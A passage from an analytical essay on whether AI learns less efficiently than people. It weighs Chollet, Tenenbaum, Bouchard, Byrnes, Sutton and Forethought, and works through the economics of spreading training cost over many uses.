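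Chollet also distinguishes a learning system from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, the procedure that trains a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is a fixed record of what that system learned. On this view, a widely capable model produced by slow training is the skilful product of an inefficient learner.

That distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because a trained model can still learn. It can pick up a new notation from its context, and in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 the best model now uses fewer actions than the typical person. That model learns new games efficiently if pretraining counts as prior knowledge, but if pretraining counts as experience, the model has had vastly more of it than any player it beat. Chollet's own rule is that systems with more built-in knowledge than people shouldn't take a test designed around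 people's inborn knowledge, because the comparison would be unfair to humans.

Under the same rule, Chollet would adjust for knowledge that evolution gave people, such as the expectation that objects persist, but not for inborn ways of learning, which he regards as intelligence itself. By his definition, children's advantage in learning from little language shrinks if it comes from inborn knowledge of the world, but not if it comes from a better inborn way of learning.

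Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, though it accepts that doing so is a sign of intelligence. Efficiency also varies with the task. Chollet notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He concludes that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we can sensibly test. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that favoured no species, and they wondered whether people would beat some learning programs on it.

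### Does needing more data mean understanding less?

Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, finds it odd that AI systems can beat biologists at protein folding without knowing what a protein or a cell is. He contrasts systems that "start very dumb and become very smart" with people, who understand simple things from the beginning and build on them. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated page on a Wellesley College website, argues that the capacity to learn is an important part of intelligence, so a system that is bad at learning can have only a narrow kind of intelligence.

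Tenenbaum's example concerns specialised programs, which would know nothing about cells even if they had needed very little data. The amount of data a language model needed describes how it learned, and its understanding is better judged by what it can now do. Suppose one engineering student learns to calculate the load on a bridge from 5 worked problems and another needs 500. If both can then analyse a new design and explain why it would fail, needing 500 problems doesn't show that the second student lacks understanding.

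They do make a correct answer weaker evidence, because the exam question may have been among the 500. Chollet makes a similar point about chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a machine may have reached the same level in a way that would not help it learn anything else. A huge training set is therefore a good reason to test a model on new material, but we can't infer from it that the model will fail. Results so far are mixed. Models have done very well on new puzzle games but, as of early 2026, badly on *CL-bench*, where they had to apply whole documents of unfamiliar knowledge.

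*AI Learning Efficiency* also claims that the methods behind language models fundamentally cannot learn language from only millions of words. The BabyLM results contradict this for much of everyday grammar but are consistent with it for conversation and world knowledge.

### One gap, two forecasts

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human-level AI is far off because nobody knows how to make machines learn as efficiently as people. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. By Bouchard's figures, it practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A 35-year-old professional who had played 16 hours a day since birth would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed at least 2,600 times as much.

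The number is uncertain. The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency estimates about 13,300 years of play from DeepMind's description of the training, which lowers the ratio to about 580. AlphaStar was also not a language model and had no general knowledge. Bouchard's more important point is that, after training, a professional who met AlphaStar a hundred times over a month could study its habits and exploit them, while AlphaStar could not adjust because its weights were fixed. Bouchard therefore puts the chance of human-level AI before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000.

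*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a similar case. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work.) It lists data efficiency with five other unsolved problems, including continual learning and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. Language models' progress in new games now counts against that claim. A related post, *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, argues that if AI that needs so much data can't even handle driving, it has little chance with science or management. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles without a driver, which weakens the premise that such AI can't handle driving.

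Bouchard's forecast is hard to defend because researchers might solve this problem next year or in fifty years, and AI might help them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI could become good at AI research while still learning inefficiently, because so much has been written about the subject, and could then discover a better way to learn. It cites human learning as proof that a better way is possible. The argument depends on a step that hasn't happened yet, and Forethought concedes that automating research may itself require data on many parts of the job. It also says it is unclear how much training efficiency has improved. The gap is a fair reason to doubt forecasts that rely only on larger training runs, but it can't justify odds as long as 1 in 1,000.

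Byrnes starts from the same gap and warns that progress could be abrupt. His argument has four steps:

- The human brain learns to do science and run companies, so some learning method can do these things.
- The genome is small, and much of the cortex repeats a similar structure about 100 million times, so the method is probably fairly simple.
- Language models don't use that method, so somebody has yet to find it.
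- Whoever finds it will need little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics card even for training, so capable systems could appear with almost no warning.

The brain is good evidence for the first step and some evidence for the second. The last step is much less certain, because a method can need less data but more computation, as when a system rereads a small corpus or simulates moves in a game. The LessWrong essay concludes that most known routes to human-like efficiency need more computation than today's systems use. Byrnes himself says he expects low computing needs mainly because of estimates of how much computation the brain performs, rather than because of data efficiency.

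He also concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear suddenly years after they first became possible, though he names a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. As he has pointed out, his forecast is compatible with Bouchard's, because it describes what would happen once the missing idea was found, not how long finding it will take.

### How much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons?

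The LessWrong essay disputes the starting point that both writers share. It argues that most of the gap disappears once comparisons account for people's earlier experience, senses and larger brains, and for the fact that developers have no reason to use less data. It predicts that world models, synthetic data and other known techniques will close most of the remaining gap.

This argument holds for many of the most dramatic ratios, including those that count only a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice and ignore all earlier experience. It is less convincing about language, because children born blind also learn to talk, and the savings measured so far leave a large gap in the amount of text. Gwern, who thinks the benefits of scale explain a great deal about intelligence, still lists the data gap among the anomalies without a good answer.

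Byrnes objects to one of the essay's methods of closing the gap. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess from about 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest in its own simulation, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still want to know about the 40 million. A person who replays a chess game in their head could have spent that time watching a real one, so he thinks imagined practice doesn't give people extra experience in the way that simulation does for a program. Such techniques are useful to an engineer who is short of data, but Byrnes considers them irrelevant to a comparison with people.

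Explaining an advantage also doesn't always remove it. Correcting a comparison that leaves out sixteen years of a person's life makes the supposed advantage smaller. But if people learn from less data because their brains are larger or because evolution found a better method, the advantage is real. The essay lists both kinds of explanation, so even a complete account of the gap would leave part of it in place.

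### Is a model without its own goals an agent?

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, told Patel in a 2025 interview that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that language models lack one. He favours the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which Legg and Hutter also quote. Sutton argues that predicting the next word is not this kind of goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.

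*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) draws on the social sciences to reach a related conclusion, that it is a mistake to treat a language model as an intelligent agent. It compares models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, a language model is like a library, which contains the results of many people's thinking but does not think or want anything itself.

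Both descriptions fit a base model well, since it only continues text. They fit less well once developers have rewarded a model for completing tasks and connected it to software that lets it act. An agent that tries a new approach after one fails is changing something outside itself, and its results depend on what it does. Some models from 2025 also kept to an assigned goal under prolonged pressure to abandon it. A model that acts can still pass on what people have written.

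Sutton's argument is stronger if it concerns where a model's goals come from and what changes when it reaches them. A model usually gets its goal from an instruction, and its weights stay the same when it reaches that goal. Neither formal definition treats this as a lack of intelligence. Legg and Hutter have the tester supply the goal through rewards, partly because animals and some machines can't understand a task explained in words. Chollet assumes that a system is trying to produce good results and says he doesn't model why. Under either definition, an agent that pursues only assigned goals could be highly intelligent, though it would lack independence, which matters for other reasons, such as who is responsible for what it does.

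### One training run and a billion uses

Inefficient learning need not limit a model's economic effect. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel stresses how badly models learn, but also explains why this may not matter to the companies that build them. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth training. But a developer can train a model on that code once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

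If training costs F, each use costs c, and people use the result n times, the average cost per use is

F/n + c

Suppose, using invented prices, that training a person to check a type of contract costs $50,000. The person checks 20,000 contracts over a career and earns $30 for each, so the average cost per contract is $32.50, including $2.50 for training. Training a model to the same standard costs $500 million, which is 10,000 times as much, but each check then costs 50 cents. The last column shows a model that learns even less efficiently and costs ten times as much to train.

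| Contracts checked | Cost per contract, $500 million training | Cost per contract, $5 billion training |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5,000.50 | $50,000.50 |
| 10 million | $50.50 | $500.50 |
| 1 billion | $1.00 | $5.50 |

The $500 million model becomes cheaper than people after about 16 million contracts. At a billion contracts, even the less efficient model costs about a sixth as much per contract as a person, and making it ten times as efficient would save less than five dollars a contract. A developer with that many customers would gain much more by entering another large market than by copying the way people learn.

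The argument weakens when a task is rare. If only 100,000 contracts of some type exist, the savings from cheaper checking can't cover the cost of training. It also weakens when the work keeps changing, because a human checker can read the new rules and carry on, while the developer may have to repeat the whole training run. Suppose customers need 40 million checks a year. If the law stays the same for ten years, one run covers 400 million checks at $1.75 each. If the law changes every three months and each change requires a new run, each run covers only 10 million checks, and the cost rises to $50.50 per check.

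In practice, a developer would first try putting the new rules in the model's context, which takes very little effort. Whether that works depends on how much is new. The model should easily handle a changed tax rate, but models have struggled with material like a whole unfamiliar system of rules.

The methods of AI research also change, and Forethought describes a resulting "paradigm tax" on the research. Today's models learned the standard techniques from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people. If a model invents a new technique, no such material exists yet, so the next model may learn it less well than the methods it replaces. AI could write the missing material, but that takes computation and time. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it.

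For other work, the data is hard to obtain. Bouchard gives the examples of psychotherapy, where nearly all sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, and private business negotiations. Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant. To train a model to do this with current methods, a developer might collect the emails and files of many successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for practice, though human owners have needed neither. Robots face a similar problem with physical skills. Patel reports that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks, although a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours.

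Forethought thinks companies could collect much of this data quickly. A thousand people in one occupation could record their screens and wear cameras, which would yield about 300 years of experience in four months. But many firms refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors, and a job that only one person does would take longer to record. Forethought's quick timetable also assumes that AI will learn as efficiently as people by then, so it doesn't show that today's methods could learn from those recordings.

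Patel distinguishes between occupations in a similar way. He thinks developers can train models for the common tasks in most office jobs, but that many jobs, including software engineering, also present new problems every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

### Do goals make learning more efficient?

The two contrasts may be connected, because a learner with a goal can look for the information it needs. Laura Schulz observes in the MIT article that nobody has ever told a toddler to put Play-Doh under the couch to catch a velociraptor. The plan won't work, but it gives the child a reason to find out how sticky Play-Doh is and what fits under a couch, and to care about the result. A model in pretraining has no reason to look for anything. Reinforcement learning narrows this difference a little because the model learns from the results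 of its own attempts, but developers still choose the tasks.

An assigned goal can be enough to produce this kind of search. Legg and Hutter describe an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every environment it might be in, weighs how likely each one is given what it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It explores whenever learning more is likely to increase its later reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need impossible amounts of computation, but it shows that an agent can learn very efficiently without choosing a goal. EMPA, a program that learned simple video games about as fast as people, is a small working example, since its designers picked the games.

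A learner can also choose its goals and learn little from them, as GPT-5 did in the potion game. GPT-5 would probably have learned more from random assignments than from its own choices, because random assignments would have made it try all six potions. Curiosity doesn't guarantee efficiency either. DeepMind's Agent57, which received extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari test, but only after far more play than any person would need.

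Researchers could use the potion game to measure how much choosing helps. They could let people and models pick their own potions in half of the games, assign potions at random in the other half, and compare scores on the final test. If people learned more when they chose and models did not, part of the human advantage would come from choosing well. If both learned equally well from random assignments, any remaining difference in efficiency would need another explanation.
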